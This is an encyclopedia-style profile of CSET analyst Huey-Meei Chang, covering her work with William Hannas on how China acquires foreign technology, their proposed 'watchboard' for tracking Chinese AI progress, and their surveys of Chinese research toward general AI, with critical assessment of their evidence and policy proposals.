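# Huey-Meei Chang: Career and Work on Chinese Technology and General AI

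## Training, language teaching and the move to CSET

Huey-Meei Chang is a specialist in Chinese science and technology at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. Since 2019 she has written about how China acquires foreign technology and about Chinese research toward artificial intelligence (AI) with the breadth of human thought. She draws on publicly available Chinese-language journal papers, government plans and laboratory websites. She has published nearly all of this work with William C. Hannas, a linguist and former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official, so most of the claims associated with her are also his.

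CSET's short staff biography, *Huey-Meei Chang*, is the main source for her career. Chang earned a bachelor's degree in mathematical statistics at National Taipei University and began work as a data analyst at the Institute of Biomedical Sciences of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. She later emigrated to the United States, where she spent 12 years teaching Chinese-language document analysis at US government agencies. She joined CSET in 2019.

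CSET does not name the agencies or give a year for her degree, her post at Academia Sinica or her emigration. If her 12 years of teaching ran without a break up to 2019, they began in about 2007, but no biography confirms this. The note on her in *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which she edited with Hannas, adds that her students were researchers at the agencies. It is not public whether the agencies employed her directly or hired her through a contractor. Both biographies describe her as a teacher, and neither mentions work as an intelligence analyst. Readers could easily assume she had done such work, because her co-author had a long intelligence career.

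### Reading Chinese technical documents

No syllabus of her courses is public either, but her later research gives a fair idea of the skill. In July 2023 CSET published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a survey of scientific papers by Hannas, Chang, the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou. The authors wanted to identify, among other things, the Chinese scientists working toward general AI and their institutions. The papers were in Chinese and English. The English ones were the hardest part, because the authors had to reconstruct each scientist's Chinese name and affiliation, and a Chinese name loses most of its information when written in the Latin alphabet.

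Writing a Chinese name in pinyin, China's official system for spelling the language in Latin letters, loses information about which characters the name contains. A Chinese name has two or three syllables, surname first, with one character for each syllable. Mandarin has only about 1,280 distinct syllables, counting differences of tone, and pinyin usually appears without tone marks, which reduces the number of distinct spellings to about 430. Roughly 7,000 characters are in common use, so each spelling represents about sixteen on average. The worst cases, *yi* and *shi*, each represent many dozens.

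Chinese surnames come from a pool of about 200 characters, so they do little to identify a person. Given names distinguish people much better, but many English-language journals shorten them to an initial. The characters 朱松纯 unambiguously identify the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. "Zhu Songchun" is less specific, "Zhu, S.C." is even less so, and "Zhu, S." is too vague to identify almost anyone.

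An affiliation printed beside the name sometimes shows which scientist is meant, but scientists change jobs and institutions change names. A robotics centre in Beijing that appears in *China's Embodied AI* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, has had at least three names since it opened in November 2023. Some scientists also use spellings that don't follow pinyin. The neuroscientist Pu Muming is also known as Mu-ming Poo, and the computer scientist Yao Qizhi as Andrew Chi-Chih Yao. Readers who don't already know these changes and spellings have to look up each one.

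For the 2023 study, the team found many of the English-language papers through the bibliographies of Chinese-language ones. Even so, they could not match 30 percent of the first authors' pinyin names with characters, a figure they reported in an endnote. That is a high rate for a team that included Hannas, who had written a book on East Asian writing systems. The workarounds fail most often for less well-known authors, so a study of this kind probably identifies China's prominent scientists fairly reliably and its junior ones much less so.

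The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "information" and "intelligence", as CSET explained in the summary of *China's STI Operations*, a January 2021 report by Hannas and Chang. An office with *qingbao* in its title may resemble a technical library, an intelligence service or something in between. Hannas and Chang's first joint report, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), kept both meanings by using the phrase "S&T information/intelligence operations", where S&T stands for science and technology. Translating the word as "intelligence" every time would make librarians sound like spies, while always using "information" may hide the fact that the state directs the collecting.

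### The basic terms

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis for decision makers that draws on publicly available material. Science and technology intelligence (the "STI" in the title of the 2021 report) is the systematic tracking of other countries' research, using public sources, secret ones or both. Chang's published work is about science and technology and uses open sources.

A large language model is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text. It answers questions, summarizes and translates by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next in a passage and adding it. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, whose current versions also handle images and sound. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Many AI scientists, especially in the United States and Europe, regard large language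 models as the most promising way to reach AGI. Others disagree, and much of Chang's writing since 2025 is about this dispute.

For a time, Chang and her co-authors tried to avoid the term AGI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) argued in *China's Advanced AI Research* that it ties the goal too closely to human beings. People who hear "general intelligence" think of a human mind, and therefore of emotion, consciousness and morality, none of which a machine necessarily needs to solve a wide range of problems. An analyst who thinks this way might overlook a capable system because it did not seem human. Chang and her colleagues preferred "general AI", meaning broadly capable AI that acts autonomously in new situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence.

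They based part of their case on Chinese grammar. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), puts "general" before "artificial intelligence". They read the phrase as describing a generalised form of AI, without the human-like "general intelligence" that the English word order suggests. They acknowledged that China had arrived at this solution "possibly without thinking about it".

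Word order alone is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists mean, particularly since, as the authors acknowledged, "artificial general intelligence" is a recognised translation of the same phrase. They had stronger evidence from usage, having examined hundreds of Chinese documents and found the term consistent with a general search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability or exceed it. They did not keep to the new term, however. The 2023 study uses both, and in 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote simply of AGI, defining it as a hypothetical state in which AI has the same cognitive abilities as a human. The definition of what they are looking for in China therefore differs slightly between reports.

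### CSET and William Hannas

CSET opened in January 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and Chang joined that year. Its stated purpose is to study how emerging technologies affect security, support academic work on the subject and give policymakers nonpartisan analysis. It planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, and by 2022 it had added biotechnology.

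Hannas is its lead analyst. According to CSET's *William Hannas*, he began his career on submarines and as a cryptanalyst, breaking foreign ciphers. He holds a doctorate in East Asian languages and linguistics from the University of Pennsylvania. He taught Chinese and Korean as an assistant professor at Georgetown while also monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. He later joined the agency's Senior Intelligence Service. Author notes in the 2023 study and again in 2025 describe him as formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis.

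Hannas had also published a good deal before CSET existed. *Asia's Orthographic Dilemma* (1997) and *The Writing on the Wall* (2003) are about Asian writing systems, the second about their supposed effect on creativity. He was also the primary author of *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013). The research on technology transfer that opens Chang's list of publications therefore continued work that Hannas had been publishing for at least six years.

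How Chang and Hannas met is not on record. Both have ties to Taipei, where Hannas studied and taught at National Taiwan Normal University, and both worked with people who read Chinese for the US government. These parallels are only suggestive. Their joint publications begin in September 2019, and neither biography mentions earlier contact.

### Titles and bylines

As far as the public record shows, Chang's title has changed once. She is listed as a research analyst in the 2019 report and in O'Reilly's *Contributors*, the list of authors for the 2021 book *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*. She still had that title on 18 November 2021, when *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) appeared in the journal *PRISM*. By December 2022 she was Senior China S&T Specialist, according to a CSET (2022) digest of its researchers' press appearances.

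The biography in *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* falls between the two, calling her both a research analyst at Georgetown and CSET's "senior China S&T analyst". The book is dated 2023, but the e-book edition, Hannas and Chang (2022), came out in July 2022. If the biography is as old as the e-book, the change was under way by then. It probably happened between November 2021 and December 2022, though author notes can lag behind a promotion. She had the same title in December 2025.

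The cover of the 2019 report names both Hannas and Chang as authors, but the acknowledgements call Hannas "author" and Chang "contributing author". They signed the introduction together. Their later reports do not make this distinction and usually list her second, directly after Hannas. She is second of five authors in *China AI-Brain Research* (2020) and second of four in the reports of 2022, July 2023 and December 2025.

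Chang is sometimes listed before Hannas, as on the May 2023 CSET report about the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In the book they edited, they wrote four of the fifteen chapters together. Chang is listed first on the chapter about foreign support and technology transfer and the one about future paths for Chinese AI, while Hannas is listed first on the chapter about neuroscience and the one about measuring risk.

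The 2020 byline is the most informative of these because the report's introduction helps explain it. Only Hannas and Chang signed the introduction, in which they thanked the other three authors for specific help: Jennifer Wang for subject knowledge, Catherine Aiken for help with a survey of scientists, and Daniel Chou for work on the data. Chang, listed second of five, was therefore evidently one of the two principal writers. The thanks for "data crunching" went to Chou, so Chang's degree in statistics isn't enough to conclude that she handled the numbers in these reports and Hannas the argument.

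The record shows almost nothing about how Hannas and Chang divided the work between them. First place on a policy report can go to the person who drafted most of it, the person who conceived it or the senior partner, and long-time co-authors may simply take turns. The even split of chapters in the book could equally reflect a real division of subjects or courtesy. Chang's name is on every major report discussed here from 2019 to 2025, usually ahead of every colleague except Hannas, which makes a merely clerical role very unlikely. But the bylines don't show which of the two first had a given idea or found a given document.

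Press coverage is a poor guide to Chang's share of the work because reporters tend to go to Hannas. When the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about open-source intelligence in late 2022, it featured him, and CSET noted Chang's part in the research in its own digest. Hannas has also testified before Congress on Chinese theft of intellectual property. The best source for views that are Chang's alone is Mercy Kuo's July 2024 interview with her in *The Diplomat*, *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI*. Kuo asked her to assess China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "It is plausible, even probable," Chang replied, and then discussed the usual predictors, which are talent, computing strength and the availability of data. Kuo interviewed Chang and Hannas together for a later piece in the same series, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*.

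## Foreign technology transfer and the case for monitoring, from 2019

Chang's first report at CSET, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), was about technology transfer, the movement of technical knowledge, people or products from one country or organisation to another. She and Hannas surveyed how China obtains AI research from other countries. They thought public discussion in the United States, which was largely about theft, missed most of what was happening because so much technology reaches China by other means.

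### Legal, illegal and extralegal channels

Hannas and Chang sorted the channels into legal, illegal and extralegal ones. Legal transfers, such as buying equipment, investing in a company, enrolling at an American university or signing a joint research agreement, break no law in the country the technology comes from. Illegal transfers include hacking, breach of contract, copyright infringement and traditional espionage. Extralegal transfers go through organisations that outsiders do not normally scrutinise, so outsiders cannot know whether a given transfer is lawful. These organisations include Chinese technology transfer centres, recruitment websites, professional associations of Chinese scientists in the United States, and business parks that Chinese authorities subsidise for people returning from study abroad.

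The business parks illustrate the difficulty. A ministry or local authority publishes a call for certain kinds of technology on government websites and brokerage portals, and through Chinese consulates. Applicants typically need at least a master's degree from abroad and the intellectual property rights to a marketable invention. The park then houses the company that turns the invention into a product. Calls began to mention AI in 2017. AI ranked eighth in one list of wanted disciplines for 2018 and second a year later, behind advanced equipment manufacturing. Hannas and Chang found start-ups in AI and related fields in parks in 22 places, all of them using intellectual property that came from work abroad. An outsider reading the call cannot tell whether an applicant owns that property outright or a former employer has a claim to it.

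China's talent programmes offer scientists abroad incentives to contribute to Chinese research. Some recipients spend a year or more in China. Others keep their foreign posts and send information back, an arrangement called "two bases" in Chinese. The best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008. Hannas and Chang searched for its name together with AI disciplines, stopped at 100 examples, and found that the recipients came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically university professors. This search can't establish how many AI scientists took part or what any of them passed on.

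The authors' central judgement was that the main practices behind AI-related transfers are not illegal. But they could not really compare these practices with illegal ones, because they worked from public sources and, in an endnote, put espionage cases, "if they exist at all", beyond the scope of an unclassified study. Their evidence supports a more modest claim, that a great deal of transfer happens through channels where there would be little to prosecute.

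### Copying and creativity

Hannas and Chang thought it complacent to assume, as many Americans did, that a country that copies will always trail in innovation. They conceded that China had historically produced less "breakthrough" science than the West, and explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of creativity. One rearranges what people in a field already know, while the other finds similarities between distant fields. In their view, China excels at the first kind, which accounts for most of what happens in science.

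The cultural half of this argument relies on broad studies of Eastern and Western thought and on Hannas's own 2003 book, and it doesn't help much in judging any particular laboratory. The practical half is stronger, because a country that spots foreign discoveries early and applies them quickly can compete without making all of them itself. The authors also pointed to important Chinese work in fields such as genomics and cryptography.

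Chang returned to the subject in *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (2021), an eighteen-chapter book that Hannas edited with the journalist Didi Kirsten Tatlow. Chang and Hannas wrote three of the chapters. The opening chapter, *Chinese Technology Transfer*, traced the practice to the mid-nineteenth century, when China had lost a series of wars and wanted Western technology without Western institutions. The official Zhang Zhidong summarized the policy as "Chinese learning as substance, Western learning for application". Hannas and Chang argued that the same formula has guided Chinese industry since 1949, with some success. They were replying to critics who have long objected that a technology depends on the society that produced it.

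In *Japan and South Korea*, their chapter on China's neighbours, Hannas and Chang noted that Japan pioneered many of the same techniques after the Second World War and that South Korea followed, though the scale differed. If all three countries behaved similarly while catching up, then catching up may explain much of what the opening chapter attributes to Chinese habits of mind. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues cited the third chapter, a case study of AI, along with the 2019 report, for the view that virtually all Chinese technology programmes benefit from foreign know-how.

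If the habits are as old as Hannas and Chang believed, foreign governments can do little to change them. The two had "low confidence" that any mixture of persuasion and penalties would work, so most of their five policy options from 2019 are things the United States could do at home. They asked the government to collect far more data on transfers, agree on standards for judging which ones are worth having, and explain its concerns to companies, universities and foreign students. They also wanted more foreign AI specialists to settle in the country, and suggested dedicated visa and green card categories, an end to numerical limits and country caps on employment-based immigration, and a route for entrepreneurs, who had no visa category. The fifth option was to train more American scientists, beginning with lessons about AI in primary school.

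### How China collects, and how the United States does

Hannas and Chang returned repeatedly to the option of data collection, using China's own system as their model. According to the CSET summary of *China's STI Operations* (2021), China's system for following foreign science dates back to statutes of 1958 and supported its development of nuclear weapons. It employs some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives. The central government directs them, but they belong to many separate organisations, and some work very close to the people who use their findings. Besides the staff of the big document-collecting institutes, the 2019 report mentions "business intelligence" groups and talent spotters attached to factories and laboratories. Managers emphasise metrics and contact with their "customers", and China's top leaders rely on the results for national decisions.

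Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting and give science and technology a lower priority. In *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Cheng (2020) complained that people could by then read the material of the US government's Open Source Center only on government-approved computers. At a House hearing in 2023, Hannas called American efforts to monitor foreign science "frankly pathetic" (The Washington Times, 2023).

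In 2019 Hannas and Chang wrote that China's spending on foreign technology had at times rivalled its research budget, using figures for 1997 to 2005. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that China's operation was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the American one, and that its budget had until recently exceeded the state's own spending on research and development. The two statements about spending may concern different budgets, but the later one is much stronger, and the older figures can't support it.

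Size is also a poor measure of harm, since anyone may read a published journal. In a Bloomberg article summarised in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas called open-source gathering "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort.

### The watchboard

The authors changed their proposal for who in Washington should do the monitoring several times. In 2019 they wanted a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, with access to secret material and staff from the intelligence agencies, law enforcement and other departments. *China AI-Brain Research* (2020) suggested a central body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence community. The January 2021 report called for a "National S&T Analysis Center" within the government. By July 2022 Hannas, Chang and their colleagues had begun to build a small version themselves, a database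 and display called a "watchboard" that tracks indicators of China's AI progress.

Hannas and colleagues gave a long list of reasons for a watchboard, many of them about rivalry with China. One was that good data would calm people down. They worried that exaggerated reports about Chinese AI could start an unnecessary arms race, as American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union once had. They also thought a watchboard might reveal chances to work with China on safety.

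The team first had to decide what to look for. Analysts already had lists of warning signs for weapons of mass destruction, but nobody had one for general AI, so the team compiled its own from the literature. The list includes bigger budgets, new buildings and the recruitment of specialists from abroad, as well as less obvious signs, such as a prominent researcher dropping out of sight or an increase in the breeding of primates for research. A second list names research topics that might matter, including whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain in software. The team also drew up search terms in Chinese and English from its reading, aiming for 100 to 200 terms.

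The team next built a data model, a database of organisations and people and the connections between them. They started with the institutions in their own report, then added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors from a database of Chinese journals. They then had to clean the records, partly to keep one person whose name had two spellings from being recorded as two people. Analysts can use the clean records to draw networks of scientists who write together or cite one another.

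In the finished design, software periodically runs the search terms against the internet, news feeds, this database and a large CSET collection of scholarly papers. It removes duplicates and sends the remaining items to an analyst as alerts. The analyst decides whether each item matters and whether to add it to the database. The watchboard is meant to identify who is taking which steps toward general AI, not to measure how close China is to it.

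The published search terms contain some surprising mistakes for a team with such strong Chinese. The Chinese for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, uses a word for the architecture of buildings. The list also includes "relative strength index (RSI)", a measure used by stock traders, probably because RSI also stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Searches on these terms would return little of use. The authors called the lists a first attempt and invited experts to help develop them.

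Hannas and colleagues described one early success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011. A 2017 survey of AGI projects worldwide had dropped the university from its inventory. In 2021 the team found a reinvigorated AI institute there, a professor discussing obstacles to AGI, and many joint papers with organisations it associated with AGI, including 93 with affiliates of the technology company Tencent. The team concluded that Xiamen was moving back toward AGI research, though it had found no "hot" programme. But joint papers show only that two groups work together, Tencent's researchers work on many things, and it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against the conclusion.

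The failure in Wuhan is more informative. The team missed a large AI computing centre that opened there in May 2021, having already passed over a clue. When they added up Chinese grants for brain-related AI research in 2018 and 2019, they excluded one of about $10.2 million to a scientist in Wuhan as an outlier, because it was more than 85 times the average grant in their table. Better software would not necessarily have helped, since the team already had the figure.

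The authors estimated that about eleven people, more than half of them linguists, could run the watchboard. They offered to hand over their methods to any non-commercial organisation in the United States or an allied country able to do the work. They wrote that no liberal democracy had such a system at the time. Officials agreed in principle, but the discussion always stopped at the question of where to put the system.

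*China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) proposed a national monitoring programme. In May 2024 the authors were still calling for a serious open-source facility within the US government, so Washington had probably not adopted their proposal by then. By 2025 they were also recommending that allied countries join the monitoring.

### Scientists who go back

The 2024 request came in a report about Chinese scientists who leave the United States. About 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent left between 2010 and 2021, according to figures from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* cited in *5 prominent Chinese scholars return home after decades at top US institutions* (Khanh Linh and Minh Nga, 2026). In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argued that China may benefit more from a scientist who stays abroad and keeps working with Chinese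 colleagues than from one who returns. They called this view contrarian, since commentators usually count each departure as an American loss and a Chinese gain.

They cited a study of the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, a programme for younger researchers. Scientists who accepted its offer typically ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by output, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 percent. A 2022 study found that recipients' output fell by 30 percent after they returned.

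The authors' main example was Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of materials who took a post at Tsinghua University in Beijing in January 2024, after about 40 years abroad. While working at Germany's Max Planck Institute, he was also "overseas director" of a Chinese national laboratory. He trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom became leading figures in China. In recent years he had spent over two months a year working in China. The authors did not accuse him of wrongdoing. They thought scientists like him collaborate because their excellence puts them in demand, and that they do not explicitly act for any government.

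The authors acknowledged that Gao is only one case, and later research has made their view harder to defend. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions brief on a 2026 working paper, reports that the quality of local scientists' work, measured by citations, rose about 8 percent in the year they collaborated with a returnee and roughly 15 percent three years later. It rose even for scientists who had other co-authors abroad, which suggests that returnees contribute something that remote collaboration does not. The productivity figures in the 2024 report covered only the returnees' own papers.

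The number of returnees also grew, from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), which covered the same research.

Hannas and colleagues gave advice that does not depend on the contrarian view. They recommended better pay and laboratories, fast-track citizenship for top scientists, clear rules on sharing data, and an end to prosecution for marginal infractions. They also suggested copying China by encouraging scientists to keep up their American ties after they return home.

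Hannas and Chang wrote about collaboration again in a *Newsweek* op-ed in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong AI models despite American restrictions on chip exports. They argued that embargoes on China "push its scientists toward creative solutions". According to CSET's *DeepSeek Shows Why U.S.-China Can Still Collaborate on Tech*, they again favoured fast-track citizenship, this time on condition that researchers respect proprietary technology.

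Two of their other proposals were much tougher. One would require anyone with a US government contract to report all professional contacts with China. The other would require members of what they called China's "technical support guilds", and participants in talent programmes, to declare their status under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who act in the United States on behalf of foreign interests.

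### The cost of suspicion

Critics say such measures harm scientists who have done nothing seriously wrong. Frank Wu, the president of Queens College in New York, collected examples for a panel on research security, COGR's *Science & Security* (2021). In one, the US government prosecuted Chunzai Wang, an award-winning climate scientist at its ocean and atmosphere agency. Chinese institutions had apparently paid him $2,100 over three years for helping students with climate research. The judge said she regretted having to decide the case, and Wang left for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu also quoted the judge who apologised to the nuclear scientist Wen Ho Lee for how unfairly the government had held him in custody.

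The same policies may also damage American research. The newspaper columnist Lo, in *‘Red scare’ in US causes multi-year flood of refugees with PhDs*, argued that fear of prosecution is sending talent to China. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argued that the more immediate danger is that the United States will wreck the conditions that attracted foreign scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also linked the departures to pandemic travel restrictions and the growing pull of China's AI industry.

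Hannas and Chang agree with much of this. Besides their proposals on citizenship and prosecution, they called in 2019 for a review of visa screening to focus it on the practices of greatest concern. Their direct reply to the charge of racism is weaker. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues dismissed the charge as a theme of Chinese propaganda and pointed out that China has monitored American science since 1958. That may answer Beijing, but Chinese American scientists who fear unfair treatment have a different complaint. The 2024 report mentions returnees' claims of racial animus and persecution but does not examine whether the claims are true.

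Part of the trouble comes from the extralegal category. In 2019 Hannas and Chang listed the people and organisations involved in such transfers, including organised alumni of Chinese technical universities and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government facilities. These entries describe who someone is, and most people who fit them may never have transferred anything improperly. They knew that the professional associations vary and that some are only loose guilds, yet they wrote in their conclusion that the Chinese state and the diaspora had responded to the challenge of AI "in lockstep".

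In 2019 they thought some of the associations might qualify for registration as foreign agents. By 2025 they wanted the members to declare themselves, which would include people who had joined for companionship or career advice. Wilful failure to register is a crime, so the proposal could lead to more of the marginal prosecutions they had asked the government to end a year earlier.

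## Documenting China's research on general AI, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, Chang and Hannas also studied what Chinese laboratories were trying to build themselves. They argued that China is seriously working toward general AI, and that many of its scientists are looking to the brain for ways to build it. Most of their evidence came from Chinese scientific papers. They got better at collecting these over the years, but it remained hard to tell from the papers how far the research had come.

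### AI and the brain

*China AI-Brain Research* (2020) is about China's national effort, begun in 2016, to "merge" AI with neuroscience. Hannas and colleagues divided this research into three areas. Brain-inspired AI models aspects of human thought in software. Connectomics maps the connections inside brains. Brain-computer interfaces pick up electrical signals from the brain, which a computer analyses and may turn into commands, for example to move a cursor.

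"Brain-inspired" can mean very little, since all AI imitates something that brains do. Chang and her co-authors distinguished a weak sense, in which a program matches some human ability by whatever means work, from a strong sense, in which researchers describe real neural processes mathematically and run the description on a computer. They were mainly interested in the strong sense. A human brain runs on about 25 watts and easily does many things that machine learning could not do in 2020, but it is extremely hard to copy. By 2020, neuroscientists had mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm and about 25,000 neurons in a fly, while a human brain has some 86 billion.

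To see whether Chinese scientists were working on the hard problems, the team searched a database of Chinese-language journals and found 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019. The annual count rose from 8 in 2010 to 112 in 2019, with a jump in 2016. The team extracted 2,191 keywords and, where possible, assigned each by hand to one of ten research problems, such as episodic memory, imagination and planning. They dropped papers whose keywords were too general, which left 352. They took this as evidence that Chinese scientists were addressing the hard problems, or at least appreciated them. The weaker claim is safer, because keywords identify a paper's subject but not how much progress the research made.

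Jennifer Wang, the team's computational neuroscientist, assessed the quality of the work. She found a core of scientists with a genuine interest in brain-inspired AI, some of whom presented innovative work at a leading international conference. She also noted that provincial institutes had happily taken extra money in 2016 and continued their existing research. This weakens the team's use of its count of 30 institutions as a sign of China's commitment.

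The authors also believed that China was combining AI with brain science before its government took much interest in AI itself. They pointed out that the 30 institutions dated on average from 2013, and new Chinese AI colleges and institutes from 2017. But the figures for the colleges and institutes cover only 2015 to 2019, so an average of about 2017 is unsurprising. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Government documents provide better evidence, since a national plan of 2006 had already made brain science and cognition a priority, while AI first appeared in a ministry notice in July 2015, as Hannas and Chang wrote in *PRISM* in 2021.

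### Asking the scientists

For the 2020 report, the team also sent an online questionnaire to 842 researchers in China. Of these, 390 specialized in brain-inspired AI and the rest worked more generally in AI or neuroscience. Only 49 completed it, a response rate of 5.8 percent. The survey ran at an unlucky time, from January to March 2020, through the Chinese New Year holiday and the outbreak of Covid-19.

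Of those 49 people, 96 percent said the world needs international structures and agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe. Hannas and colleagues wrote that Chinese scientists agree on this "almost unanimously", which is too much to conclude from 47 answers. Scientists who answer an American university's questionnaire are probably keener on international cooperation than their colleagues, and 86 percent of the respondents had studied or worked abroad, though the 793 people who did not complete the survey may think the same. Supporting an agreement also doesn't necessarily mean being worried about AI safety, and respondents described concern about it in China as moderate. The specialists were more likely than the generalists to say there was none.

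About three-quarters of respondents expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI someday, and most of those put it more than ten years away. The authors found no sign of an imminent breakthrough and thought China was unlikely to reach AGI soon. They saw nothing in their data to justify an AI race, though they were less confident about what might happen after ten years.

By November 2021, Hannas and Chang had made a more specific forecast in *PRISM*. They called AGI through brain-inspired research improbable within five years, but thought AGI possible in some form by the end of the decade. They used the same 352 papers and survey, along with new figures on AI conferences, so the nearer date was largely a matter of judgement.

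The article also lists China's advantages, including its near monopoly on laboratory monkeys and its supply of AI researchers. Half the papers accepted for one major AI conference in 2020 had at least one author with a Chinese affiliation. Leading Chinese scientists complained that their country was weak in basic theory. Hannas and Chang called these complaints "valid but vacuous", because theory circulates freely and China is good at using other people's. The article ends with recommendations on AI safety, technology transfer and monitoring. Hannas and Chang were "daunted" to have to make them, because proposing policy was "something not encouraged in our former lives".

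### Five routes and 29 organisations

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas and colleagues widened the search beyond brain science to anyone in China working toward general AI. They preferred this term to AGI because it did not make the human mind the standard. They borrowed three definitions of intelligence that could fit both machines and people: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and efficiency at solving problems across different domains. By these definitions, a program that does only one thing, however well, is not intelligent, and they called narrow AI an oxymoron.

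They then described five ways in which someone might, in principle, build general AI:

- Study intelligent human behaviour and write algorithms that imitate it. Most AI researchers take this approach, which includes deep learning.
- Reverse-engineer a human brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge from the copy.
- Run algorithms fast enough to repeat the work that natural selection did over the course of evolution.
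- Build a system that can achieve a wide range of goals in its own way, without using human intelligence as the model.
- Connect people to computers through brain-computer interfaces, so that the two together can do more than either alone.

For the survey of Chinese organisations, the authors reduced these to three areas: mainstream computing, brain-inspired research, and interfaces together with chips that imitate the structure of the brain. They listed ten organisations in each. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is on two lists, so the total is 29.

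The institutions were selected for their standing, accomplishments, published research and stated intentions. Stated intentions are the weakest of these grounds, because companies promoting a new model have good reason to claim such ambitions. Tencent's developers called their game-playing AI a "seed" for general AI, and Alibaba's research arm said it wanted to bring its model close to human level. Bohai University seems to have been included mainly because of one professor, Liu Kai, who organises AGI conferences and works with a prominent American specialist.

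The three areas also overlap, as Chang and her coauthors warned. They put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence under brain-inspired research, although it built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. They put the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has chosen not to build such models, under mainstream computing. The lists are useful for identifying whom to watch, and Chang and her coauthors used them to start their watchboard, but the lists are a poor guide to how much China is investing in each route.

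The broad definition also leaves no point at which anyone could say that China had succeeded or failed. The authors wrote that it was "irrelevant" whether the research led to human-level AI, because very capable AI would have comparable effects, a position that makes sense as advice to a government. They acknowledged that nobody had a measure of progress toward general AI, or a clear line between ordinary and "advanced" AI. They did not address how China's future abilities would compare with those of other countries.

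Hannas and colleagues looked at how Chinese scientists feel about the goal of general AI. In an international survey published in 2018, the median forecast was that human-level machine intelligence was 28 years away among researchers from China and 76 among those from the United States. Hannas and colleagues thought such optimism could help China reach the goal, for instance by leading scientists to ignore safety concerns that slow other countries down.

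Hannas and colleagues cited three chapters of *Chinese Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Chang and Hannas edited, as background for their statements that the state is involved throughout Chinese AI and that Chinese planners know AI's uses in war. Ngor Luong and Ryan Fedasiuk wrote the chapter on state plans and funding, Karen Sutter and Zachary Arnold wrote the one on companies, and Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein wrote the one on the Chinese military.

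### Eight steps to 850 papers

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, the 2023 CSET study, checked such claims against the scientific literature. The team followed an eight-step procedure, which they hoped other analysts would use for other subjects and countries.

The team began by listing abilities that machine learning had trouble with and sorting them into 12 categories. These included memory, perception, artificial emotion, learning through a body, and "sensemaking", which covers common sense and reasoning about causes. Large language models fell under generative AI, but the team did not concentrate on them. They wrote search terms in Chinese and English for each category.

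In the second step, the team searched the internet and several large collections of academic papers for these terms. This produced about 500 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, the years after China's national AI plan. In the third step, the team removed irrelevant papers, such as those on pure neuroscience. They kept ordinary machine-learning papers that aimed at human-like abilities, even if the research drew nothing from biology.

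In the fourth step, the team used the best papers to find more. To qualify, a paper needed at least three points. It received two if the team's expert thought it significant, and one each for a well-ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers passed. The team found some 130 more by searching for other work by the same authors. They also looked for papers by Chinese AI scientists they knew from earlier research, and went through institute websites and recent conference proceedings. After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers.

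In the fifth step, the team merged the collections and worked out which names belonged to the same person or institution. The team then assessed the papers' content, identified the leading scientists and institutions, and judged where the field was heading.

The team found work in all 12 categories, and another 61 papers that discussed AGI without addressing a particular problem. The 850 papers had more than 2,000 authors. The team recorded only three or four names from each paper, which gave them about 1,760 different Chinese authors at 370 Chinese institutions. They took these numbers as a sign of widespread interest. But only 245 of the 1,760 appear on more than one paper in the five years. Many Chinese scientists may touch on the subject only briefly, or the team may have missed much of their other work.

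### How far the evidence goes

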